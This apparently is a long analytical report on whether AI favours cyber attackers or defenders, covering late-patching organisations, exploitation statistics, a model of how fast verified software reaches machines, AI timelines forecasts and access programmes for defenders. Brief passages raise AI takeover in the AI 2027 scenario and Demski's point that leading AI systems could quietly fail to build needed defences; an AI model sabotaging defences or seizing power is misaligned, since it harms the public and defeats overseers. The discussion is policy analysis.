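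### Organisations that update late

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the usual debate about whether AI favours attack or defence leaves out most companies. Some large technology firms may well use AI to formally verify their software. The rest, which Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations, rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

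These companies have mostly got away with it. Murphy and Stone think this is because there are fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies, and a skilled person's time is expensive. An attacker goes ahead only if

$$pG > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the gain and $c$ is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a small clinic would yield \$20,000 and an attack has a 10% chance of working, so the expected gain is \$2,000. If the attack takes several days of skilled work worth \$5,000, nobody bothers. If an AI agent can do it for \$200, the clinic becomes a target, although it hasn't changed anything.

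Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let people without technical training launch attacks and to make attacks harder to trace, because AI agents would not show the habits and working hours that help identify a human attacker. AI would help attackers turn a published flaw into a working exploit sooner and find the machines that still have it. Those who now update late would then have to update faster than today's best defenders do, because everyone would have less time.

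The two main examples predate modern AI. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than \$4 billion in losses, though the attackers collected only about \$250,000. In the same year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. It started patching at once and finished in a few days, but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and took the records of about 148 million Americans.

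Equifax wasn't slow to react, but it lacked a reliable list of its own software. An audit years earlier had recommended keeping one and automating patches. AI agents could plausibly help with this, since searching a network for forgotten software is tedious and well defined. But Equifax already had the advice and the budget to act on it, and its managers had not treated the work as urgent.

Murphy and Stone's argument also implies that late updaters will have more reason to change. Switching to proven software would save the hospital in the previous section's example \$50,000 but cost it \$80,000. If attacks became twice as likely, it would save \$100,000, and switching would make sense. Murphy and Stone expect most companies to do this calculation only after an attack has hurt them.

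One objection is that attackers already avoid doing so much damage that governments have to respond. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint will be harder when many more people can attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage anyway. They accept that some good security reaches small firms through the products of large ones. A clinic that keeps its records with a large cloud company gets many of that company's patches without doing anything, so the argument is strongest for organisations that run their own old systems.

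### Whether attackers have used the extra time

If AI were making attacks quick and easy, signs of it should appear in the data on which flaws attackers exploit. Garrity (2026) collected these data for VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which was about the same as the rate for all flaws. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 that VulnCheck had credited to Anthropic by November. One of the two was in Ghost, a system for running websites, and let a stranger read the site's database.

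The low number is encouraging, but it comes mostly from flaws that researchers found first and reported privately. If criminals found a flaw with AI, they would use it before anyone published it, and nobody would record it as AI-found. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication is a better indicator of such secret discoveries. It fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, so there is no sign yet of a surge.

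The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. This covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. The median could also have fallen even if attackers got no quicker, because the number of published flaws rose by 45% in six months, and when more flaws are new, more of the exploited ones will be new too. The number exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, close to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports faster growth using a different measure. It counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

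Although the median time to patch (43 days) is shorter than the median time to exploitation (80 days), about 200 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 would have been under attack within a month, before the typical organisation had installed the patch. For flaws with evidence of exploitation, the US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching in as little as three days.

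VulnCheck's figures don't really test Murphy and Stone's prediction, because VulnCheck counts flaws and Murphy and Stone are worried about victims. WannaCry needed only one main flaw. If AI let attackers use the same 495 flaws against ten times as many clinics, VulnCheck's count would not change. Verizon's data come closer to testing the prediction. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches. Simulint says this is 55% more than the year before, which puts the earlier share at about 20%. The rise fits the prediction, but the share could also have risen because other ways in became less common, and Verizon's data don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

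*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of AI attackers with AI defenders. It reports 23 matches on a hacking-competition platform, each lasting 15 minutes and played between two teams of Claude Sonnet 4 agents. The teams had identical machines with security flaws. On each team, one agent tried to break into the other team's machine while another repaired their own.

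The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team attempts, and the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Under stricter definitions of success, the defenders' rate did not differ significantly from the attackers'. Defenders patched a flaw and kept the machine's services running throughout in 23.9% of attempts, and they did both and kept the attackers out in 15.2%.

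This is weak evidence that the two sides are evenly matched. The rates of 15.2% and 28.3% represent seven and thirteen successes, with 46 attempts on each side, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The defenders also started with full control of their own machine, while the attackers had only its network address. The model was already old by late 2026, and some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested.

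The drop from 54.3% to 23.9% is probably the most useful result. In more than half of the cases where an agent patched something, its machine did not keep all its services running, though the patch wasn't always the cause. Hospitals delay updates partly because they fear such interruptions, so an agent that fixes flaws quickly but often breaks services would not help a hospital patch much faster. The agents in the contest also didn't have to wait for a maintainer's release or an administrator's permission, which account for much of the delay outside the contest.

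## Whether defence can arrive in time under short timelines

To arrive in time, verified software must reach its users before the danger does. Nobody can predict either date well, but a rough calculation shows which steps in the delay matter most and how late a defender might be.

### A simple model of the delay

Count the months from the day someone decides to replace a risky component with a proven one. Writing the specification takes $S$ months. The proof would take $P$ months without AI, and AI makes that work $a$ times faster. Maintainers and vendors then need $R$ months to accept, test and release the result. The first users can install it after

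$$D = S + \frac{P}{a} + R$$

months. After that, the model assumes that the same fraction of the remaining machines switches every month, so the number still running the old version halves every $h$ months. This $h$ is the uptake half-life. From month $D$ onwards, the share of machines that run the proven version at month $t$ is

$$1 - 2^{-(t-D)/h}.$$

With the illustrative values $S=1$, $P=36$, $a=36$, $R=6$ and $h=12$, AI cuts the proof from three years to one month, so $D = 1+1+6 = 8$ months. Half the machines have the proven version by month 20, and 90% have it by about month 48.

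Suppose one company owns the software and updates its users' machines automatically. With $R=1$ and $h=1$, and everything else the same, $D=3$ and 87.5% of machines have the new version at month 6. This is probably optimistic, because Mozilla controls Firefox's updates and took about eight months to get HACL*'s first routine from the published proof to the public.

The next table starts from the slower case and changes one number at a time.

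| Case | Half of machines | 90% of machines |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI ($a=1$) | month 55 | month 83 |
| Illustrative case | month 20 | month 48 |
| Instant proof | month 19 | month 47 |
| Release in 3 months instead of 6 | month 17 | month 45 |
| Uptake half-life of 6 months instead of 12 | month 14 | month 28 |

The 36-fold speed-up saves 35 months. Even an infinitely fast prover would save only one more month, because $S$, $R$ and $h$ don't depend on $a$. Halving the half-life brings the 90% mark forward by 20 months.

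The value of 12 months for $h$ is a guess. Verizon's median of 43 days for ordinary patches would correspond to a half-life of about 1.4 months, but switching to a new component usually takes more work than installing a patch. The model overestimates adoption by assuming that every machine eventually updates. If a fifth never do, the share cannot exceed 80%. The model also underestimates the speed of adoption when a project starts integration before the proof is finished.

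High average adoption can still leave one group of machines exposed. If automatic updates from one operator cover 80% of machines and the other 20% follow the slower case, about 85% of all machines run the proven version at month 13. Nearly all the rest are in the slow group, and an attacker can look for them. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about small organisations, local governments and volunteer maintainers. It argues that faster progress in defensive AI may not help the most exposed people, because an attack scales across many weak targets while a defence has to work in each messy environment.

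### The adaptation buffer

One deadline is when ordinary criminals gain AI attack capabilities. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before that an adaptation buffer. It starts when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available.

The buffer exists because training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. An attacker who wants to break into a power grid needs only a model that is good enough. Toner estimates that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She doubts that governments could hold back a fixed capability for long, since they would have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

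The lag between frontier models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is a rough measure of the buffer. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the leading Chinese developer was about seven months behind the American leaders. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so seven months is a reasonable proxy for the open-weight lag.

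Neither figure measures hacking skill directly. An open model could match an older leading model on general tests and still be worse at long intrusions, which would lengthen the buffer. Attackers who steal a model or get around a released model's safeguards would shorten it. The buffer's starting date is also uncertain. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April, and most defenders could not use it in those weeks.

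With a seven-month buffer, the model's slower case protects nobody, because the first installation comes in month 8. The single operator reaches 94% within the seven months, but at Mozilla's pace ($R=8$, $h=1$) even it has released nothing by then.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting a capability clearly before anyone has it. If defenders had forecast the skill a year earlier and started then, they would have 19 months instead of seven, and the slower case would reach 47%. Some of the work would have to wait for the AI, but defenders could begin the specification, the interface and the agreement with the vendor without it.

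Verification also has an advantage over patching, because a proof doesn't have to be redone each time attackers improve. A better model next year will find flaws that today's tools miss, so defenders who rely on patches have to find and fix flaws before attackers use them at every new level of ability. Defenders who verify their software but miss one buffer can still have the proven version in place for the next.

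Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and the possible loss of control over AI systems, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Her argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that seize power.

### The arrival of automated AI research

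The other deadline is when AI systems begin doing most AI research. It matters even if no attack happens then, because capabilities could start improving much faster than institutions can respond.

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known forecasts of short AI timelines. Some of its members wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone by 2030. The group now tracks two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI system so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

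In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then tried a method that is simple enough to work by hand. They start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

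$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$$

doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The projected date depends heavily on the starting point. An earlier METR study of programmers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04, the gain must double almost nine times, and the date moves to 2030. With Kokotajlo's starting point and the doubling time of about three and a half months that Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date moves to November 2027. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can finish, gave dates similar to those from the uplift method. The agreement is encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

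In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, that they all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecasts because of METR's report on Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of that, then AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times, which puts reality about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

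A forecast that moves this far on one report is not very stable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even among people who worry about extreme risks, most expect them in a few years rather than a few months. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. An earlier model by AI Futures Project forecaster Eli Lifland gave December 2028 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, while his own judgement gave 2030. In August he thought 2030 looked more right.

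Naam disputes the whole approach. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies, which is messier than benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of job OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His evidence conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and METR studied Anthropic, which Naam mostly leaves out because it hasn't released comparable data.

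The next table shows what share of machines would have the proven version at each deadline, for a project that starts in December 2026.

| Deadline | Several institutions ($D=8$, $h=12$) | One operator ($D=3$, $h=1$) | One operator at Mozilla's pace ($D=10$, $h=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, a short open-weight lag | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 months, the August estimate of the lag | 0% | 94% | 0% |
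| 13 months, the end of 2027 | 25% | over 99% | 88% |
| 24 months, Toner's couple of years | 60% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 49 months, the end of 2030 (Lifland's earlier median year) | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the short forecasts are right, claim 4, that the danger arrives before adoption is complete, looks right for organisations that depend on a chain of suppliers. A determined company that controls its own updates would probably finish in time, unless the deadline is only a few months away.

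If the deadline were equally likely to fall after 7, 13, 25 or 60 months, the slower case would reach 46% on average. Zvi argues that any plan is bad if it presumes the crucial events come after 2027, or if it presumes they come in 2027 and has no fallback. By that standard, verification is reasonable as part of a plan but a poor choice as the whole plan.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody slows down on purpose, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes do. If pauses pushed the end-of-2027 deadline back by six months while hospitals and vendors kept working, the slower case would reach 47% instead of 25%.

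### Dickson and the specification

Dickson, a critic of using formal verification to make AI safe, argued in 2024 that AI would help too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought the hard part was $S$, because someone has to describe the world precisely before anyone can prove anything about it.

Dickson's main example was a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can never produce anything harmful. Such a proof would need a model of how a new virus affects a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind modelled 20 minutes of a single simple cell with two billion atoms, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts to fields where experts have already worked for millions of hours. Dickson therefore expected decisive help to come only from superintelligence, after the threats had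 already arrived.

In the model, $P/a$ can therefore fall to nearly zero while $S$ stays at decades. The fast proofs of 2026 don't refute him, since he had already conceded that AI would help with proofs. The DeepMind team reported that most of its effort on Signal went into specifications, which is some evidence for his view.

But Dickson's argument mostly concerns the physical world. His example of a success is the software of the Mars lander Perseverance, which engineers checked for internal faults. The check guaranteed nothing about the landing, but he thinks such checks are worth having and would like more of them for the software in power plants and water treatment. For a property like memory safety, $S$ can be short because nearly the same specification works for every program.

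Defenders of the more ambitious proposals reply that Dickson attacked a stronger claim than some of them had made. Proving that a synthesis machine will refuse a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This narrower claim is achievable because it leaves out the hardest cases, and the machine would still accept a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a popular software testing library, makes a similar objection. He separates the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and argues that each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. Even if an AI system is proved safe relative to a model of the world, somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems. The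 share in the tables covers only what a specification covers, so a fully verified hospital could still have an AI assistant that misbehaves through commands it has permission to give.

### Omohundro and who does the work

Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark has argued for building provably safe systems, disputes that defenders lack the labour. If AI progresses as fast as the short forecasts imply, he expects it to do most of the work, so programmers won't have to learn formal verification, only realise that it matters and tell their AI systems to do it. In the model, this means he expects $a$ to be very large. AI could also take over much of the integration work included in $R$.

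The evidence from 2026 supports Omohundro on $a$, since one person and a set of agents produced SafeJIT in four weeks. But this doesn't settle the question, because the proof takes only one of the eight months before the first installation. One of his critics accepted that AI would automate the proofs but worried about changing people's habits and replacing old infrastructure, especially physical equipment, an objection that concerns $h$.

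Omohundro largely concedes this. He expects society to replace insecure power-grid controllers, train networks and phone systems only after large AI-driven attacks, so he wants detailed designs ready beforehand. In the model, such preparation could still matter. Suppose a disaster in month 12 frightens everyone into updating faster, so that $h$ drops from 12 months to 2. A proven version released in month 8 would reach 90% of machines by month 18. If work on it began only after the disaster, the first release would come in month 20 and reach 90% near month 27.

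Python's maintainers did roughly this when they adopted much of HACL* after a vulnerability in Python. The plan's weakness is that it doesn't protect whoever is hit first. That may be tolerable if the first disaster is another WannaCry, but it would be terrible if people couldn't recover from it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a "normal" technology, which changes the economy slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They therefore agree that $h$ is large for institutions. But they argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this delay won't push back the deadline for misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without going through organisational adoption.

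Their conclusion differs from that of the five-step argument. They think restrictions on AI models can gain a few months at most, which makes it urgent to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. Besides proven software, resilience includes rewards for people who report flaws, better testing and better patching, many of which don't have to wait for $S$, $P$ or a new component. A hospital that gets the proven version in year three might get a security test in month two.

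Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is historical. Tools that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of defence. They admit that the early internet was much less secure, with a period in which teenagers could bring down major websites.

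The precedent is useful but is limited evidence about hospitals, because the earlier tools mostly helped companies that write software, and the delay is longest at organisations that install it. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk. They also think resilience has lagged because it needs many decision-makers to act together, which the US government is bad at. $R$ and $h$ are large for a similar reason.

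### Garfinkel and Dafoe on scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives defenders a reason to welcome better tools even if attackers have them too, because the defender wins once both sides can find every flaw. This depends on what they call local defence superiority, meaning that an attacker gains nothing at a point the defender has fully covered. If that condition fails, or the defender can't cover every point, scale can favour the attacker without limit. In their missile defence example, if each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time and both sides launch equal numbers, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten. The defender can't just keep adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

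Software is like the missile case until people install the fix. In effect, Garfinkel and Dafoe set $R$ and $h$ to zero. Even if both sides find every flaw, an attacker can use all of them against a given machine until that machine updates. In the earlier toy calculation with 100 flaws, better flaw-finding could help the defender only once the chance $q$ that a machine has the fix exceeded one half. In the illustrative case, $q$ passes one half at month 20, and until then better tools on both sides make the typical machine less secure.

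Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers' and defenders' automated tools may find the same flaws, which would help defenders. Suppose software has 100 flaws, each side finds half of them, and half the machines have the fixes. If the two sides search independently, an attacker has 37.5 usable flaws on the average machine, but if they find exactly the same ones, the attacker has 25. Such overlap fits a world in which everyone uses a few similar AI models. Even then, the attacker can use every flaw that both sides know about on every machine that hasn't updated.

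The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. AI-written code adds them, but a proof for each release would keep some of them out. Verification therefore gets defenders to the favourable end of the curve sooner, but only for the flaws it covers and only on machines that run the proven version.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes the most direct challenge to $R$ and $h$. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts his reply to the scenario with Kokotajlo's comments. Buterin grants the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument but objects to its assumption that only the attacker benefits. He thinks that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings by then. In the model, $h$ would then shrink as AI improves instead of staying at 12 months.

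He expects software to favour defence in the long run, because developers with strong AI would find or rule out flaws before releasing their code. He makes exceptions for software that isn't critical to security and for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want, which is Dickson's point about $S$ again. He also doesn't think protection has to be complete, because the likelihood that an attack will partly fail may deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

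His disease example shows how partial defences combine. If cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold, faster detection threefold and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, together they cut it by a factor of $4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$, about enough to stop measles from spreading. Similarly, a fix installed on only some machines could stop a computer worm's growth. If each infected machine passes the worm to four others before anyone cleans it, then once three quarters of machines have the fix, each infection causes only one more on average and the outbreak stops growing. In the slower case, three quarters of machines have the fix at month 32, long before 90% do.

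Buterin says defence can succeed only if local authorities run their own physical security, the leading AI cannot hack every defence at once, and it does not control people's beliefs so thoroughly that nobody prepares. Kokotajlo doubts that these conditions will hold. He expects power to concentrate in one or two companies, and he thinks a defender's AI that is six months behind would probably lose. Abram Demski adds that the best AI systems in the scenario are all on the same side, so they could quietly fail to build the defence that mattered. Tom Davidson replies that people could ask human experts to list useful defences and notice if the AI had missed an obvious one. He also thinks six months is short compared with the years it takes to build new infrastructure.

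Part of this dispute is about whether AI progress is exponential or faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explains that if every AI system grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The length of task that AI can complete now doubles about every four months, so a leader can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as a follower seven months behind can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would make the leader's tasks about 11 times as long. METR's report on Anthropic points towards this kind of acceleration, so the evidence for short timelines is also evidence against Buterin's most optimistic case.

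He acknowledges that his own timelines are longer than 2027 and that his argument gets stronger the longer they are. Kokotajlo agrees that more time would leave more room for defence. Neither has much evidence that AI shortens installation. So far, the median time to patch has instead got longer while the models were improving quickly. A hospital may eventually let an AI agent update its systems overnight, which would reduce $h$, but someone at the hospital has to agree to that first.

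## Ways to shorten the delay for defenders

AI has already cut the time it takes to prove a program correct, but maintainers and vendors still have to release the proven version, and everyone else has to install it. A proposal can shorten the wait for either step, let defenders start earlier, or postpone the danger.

### Giving defenders access first

Differential access means shaping who can use a powerful AI system so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the idea in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). IAPS argues that developers usually decide who gets a skill by asking how people could misuse it, and rarely ask which defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone doesn't keep the skill from attackers for long, because they can use open models slightly behind the frontier, steal a model or build one. It does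 keep the skill from hospitals. IAPS describes three approaches, which a developer can mix:

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | lower-risk skills | everyone, with extra help for important defenders | attackers can use it too |
| Manage Access | medium-risk and some higher-risk skills | vetted defenders, under identity checks and monitoring | complicated to run, and may limit adoption |
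| Deny by Default | the highest-risk skills | a select few, at the extreme only the developer and governments | most defenders see little of the benefit |

Which defenders get a model depends on how dangerous it is, how securely they can handle it, and how many other people rely on them. The more capable the model, the more competent a defender has to be to get it. A clinic with one technician is unlikely to qualify, so it would usually have to benefit indirectly. For instance, IAPS suggests that the holder of a tightly restricted model could run simulated attacks for other organisations and share the results without giving them access to the model.

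It also suggested that a small group of trusted organisations, whose software many others depend on, work with a developer to find and fix flaws. Project Glasswing looks very much like this. When the project launched in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large partners and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers, which the first group had barely covered.

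In August, Anthropic made the model's successor available through its scanning tool, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). According to SecurityWeek, customers submit code they own and receive a list of findings but no direct access to the model, and a person has to approve any fix. This is close to the indirect service that IAPS had in mind for weaker defenders.

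OpenAI gave more organisations access to its models and based the level of access on trust. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers. One uses the company's ordinary models for common defensive work, and the other gives approved organisations specialised cyber models. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. OpenAI has also given access to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

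The published results are good but small in scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95%. The Polish agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. It confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes blocked the attacks it had seen, but each router's owner still has to install the fixes.

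Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be 0.1 percent of it and Daybreak's 2,000 organisations would be 1 percent. These shares understate the protection, since a fix by a large vendor reaches all its customers.

The order in which defenders got access may matter more than how many did, because the organisations that update most slowly generally started last. IFP estimates that open-weight models lag the leading American models by around eight months. At that pace, they would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, in early December 2026. The first partners had all eight months before then, the water and power companies that joined in June had six, and a utility that accepted OpenAI's subsidised access in September had three.

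A government can also withdraw access to a model. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration barred use of Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Defenders lost about two weeks while the restrictions were in place.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) makes the best-developed argument that managing access isn't enough. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the IAPS report and coined the term, complain that the companies have adopted only half of the idea. Restricting a model gives defenders time but no plan for using it. The two compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years. Too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

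They want governments to do three things with the time. The first is to choose whom to help, based on how many others an organisation serves or how much harm its failure would do. The second is to pay for turning models into tools that work in a particular setting. A hospital can't use a general-purpose model safely without software built around its own systems, and security companies have little reason to build it for such a small, fragmented market. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building a hospital-scale simulation to test them on. The third is to send engineers to work inside organisations that can't install the tools alone.

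This diagnosis fits the Equifax breach, where the company had the advice and the money it needed but was poorly organised. There is much less evidence for the remedies, because the hospital programme is still building its tools and the national corps of engineers is only a proposal. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that restricting a model delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims about it hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

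For formally verified software, early access mainly lets work start sooner. The programmes focus mostly on finding and patching flaws, although a partner could use the same model to write proofs.

### Verifying shared components first

Verifying a program takes the same effort whether one machine or a billion run it. So it makes sense to start with components that many systems share, and among those, with the ones that a single operator can update for everybody. Starting there shortens the time needed for both release and installation.

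In theory, hypervisors are the best candidates for shortening the delay. A hypervisor runs many virtual computers on one physical computer and keeps them apart, which lets cloud companies put different customers on the same hardware. The cloud company runs the hypervisor, so its customers don't have to install anything. However, Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, the hypervisor Amazon built for its cloud. The flaw could let a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, which a hypervisor is supposed to prevent. Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, a memory-safe language, but that did not prevent the flaw.

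Verifying Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take about 5 person-years, or one year for a team of five, by the rule of thumb for proof effort and assuming a hundredfold speed-up from AI. That is probably optimistic, because a hypervisor does many things at once and proof tools handle concurrent code worst. Firecracker also relies on the Linux kernel for part of the separation, and Linux is far too large to verify.

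Cryptographic libraries have the best record, as the use of HACL* in Firefox and Apple's and Microsoft's proofs of their own code show. Another reason to start there is the dashboard's list of 13 public vulnerability records for the cryptographic library wolfSSL. Six concern memory errors, all rated low or medium by the maintainers or reviewers. The six rated high or critical are all failures of the cryptography itself, such as accepting a forged signature or skipping the check that a message is intact. Proving memory safety would have caught none of these six, but proving that the code matches the published standard should have caught most of them. Cryptography is one of the few fields that has such a standard.

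Most compilers look less promising, because a verified compiler protects only the programs rebuilt with it and attackers rarely get into systems through compiler errors. The just-in-time compilers in web browsers are an exception, because attackers target them and browser makers update most users automatically. A real browser's engine is much larger than SafeJIT and changes constantly, but the browser maker could plausibly verify the most exposed parts first.

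IFP proposes a version that covers more code but guarantees less, called the Great Refactor, in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. Nobody would have to write a specification for each program, which is the hardest part of verification. The translation would eliminate most memory errors but leave flaws like the serious ones in wolfSSL. Maintainers would also have to accept an entirely new codebase, a bigger change than they had to accept with HACL*.

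Attackers can respond to verification by targeting the parts of a system that haven't been verified. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, the four flaws that attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. These are commercial products, so only their makers can easily verify them, and customers often install the updates themselves. The components that are easiest to verify overlap only partly with the ones attackers exploit most.

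Updating everyone at once also spreads mistakes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. A proof reduces that risk for errors the specification covers, but an error in the specification of a shared library would affect every system that uses it. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few machines first, though this delays the full rollout by some weeks.

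### Paying and staffing maintainers and late updaters

AI companies have mostly offered maintainers credit for their own products. Glasswing launched with up to $100 million in credit, and Anthropic's August fund added $35 million. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to recipients including water systems, power grids, local governments, small banks and open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that this is also credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months.

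Much less cash is available. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the flaws they describe, according to the Atlantic Council.

At $250,000 for an engineer's year, $12.5 million pays for 50 years of work, or about 11,500 working days. Maintainers have roughly 4,500 reports from Anthropic without a known patch, so the money would cover about two and a half days on each. In theory that is nearly enough, though Anthropic isn't the only one sending reports. But a newly hired engineer doesn't know the code, and the volunteer who does still has to review the change. The money works best when it pays existing maintainers to spend more hours on the project, or an engineer to stay long enough to earn the maintainers' trust.

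Credits for AI models help where reading code or writing a fix is the slow part. Using AI models in the proofs of Microsoft's SymCrypt code cost perhaps $50,000, so $1 billion would cover 20,000 projects of that size. Computing is not what holds verified software back. Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, complained in November that Glasswing was shifting the work of sorting reports onto the maintainers it had promised to help, according to Infosecurity Magazine. More free scanning would add to that work unless it came with people to help sort the reports.

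IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell project has $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers behind it, and by late 2026 it had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*. Engineers test each AI-written patch before customers get it. Lightwell then backports the fix, applying it to the old version a customer already runs.

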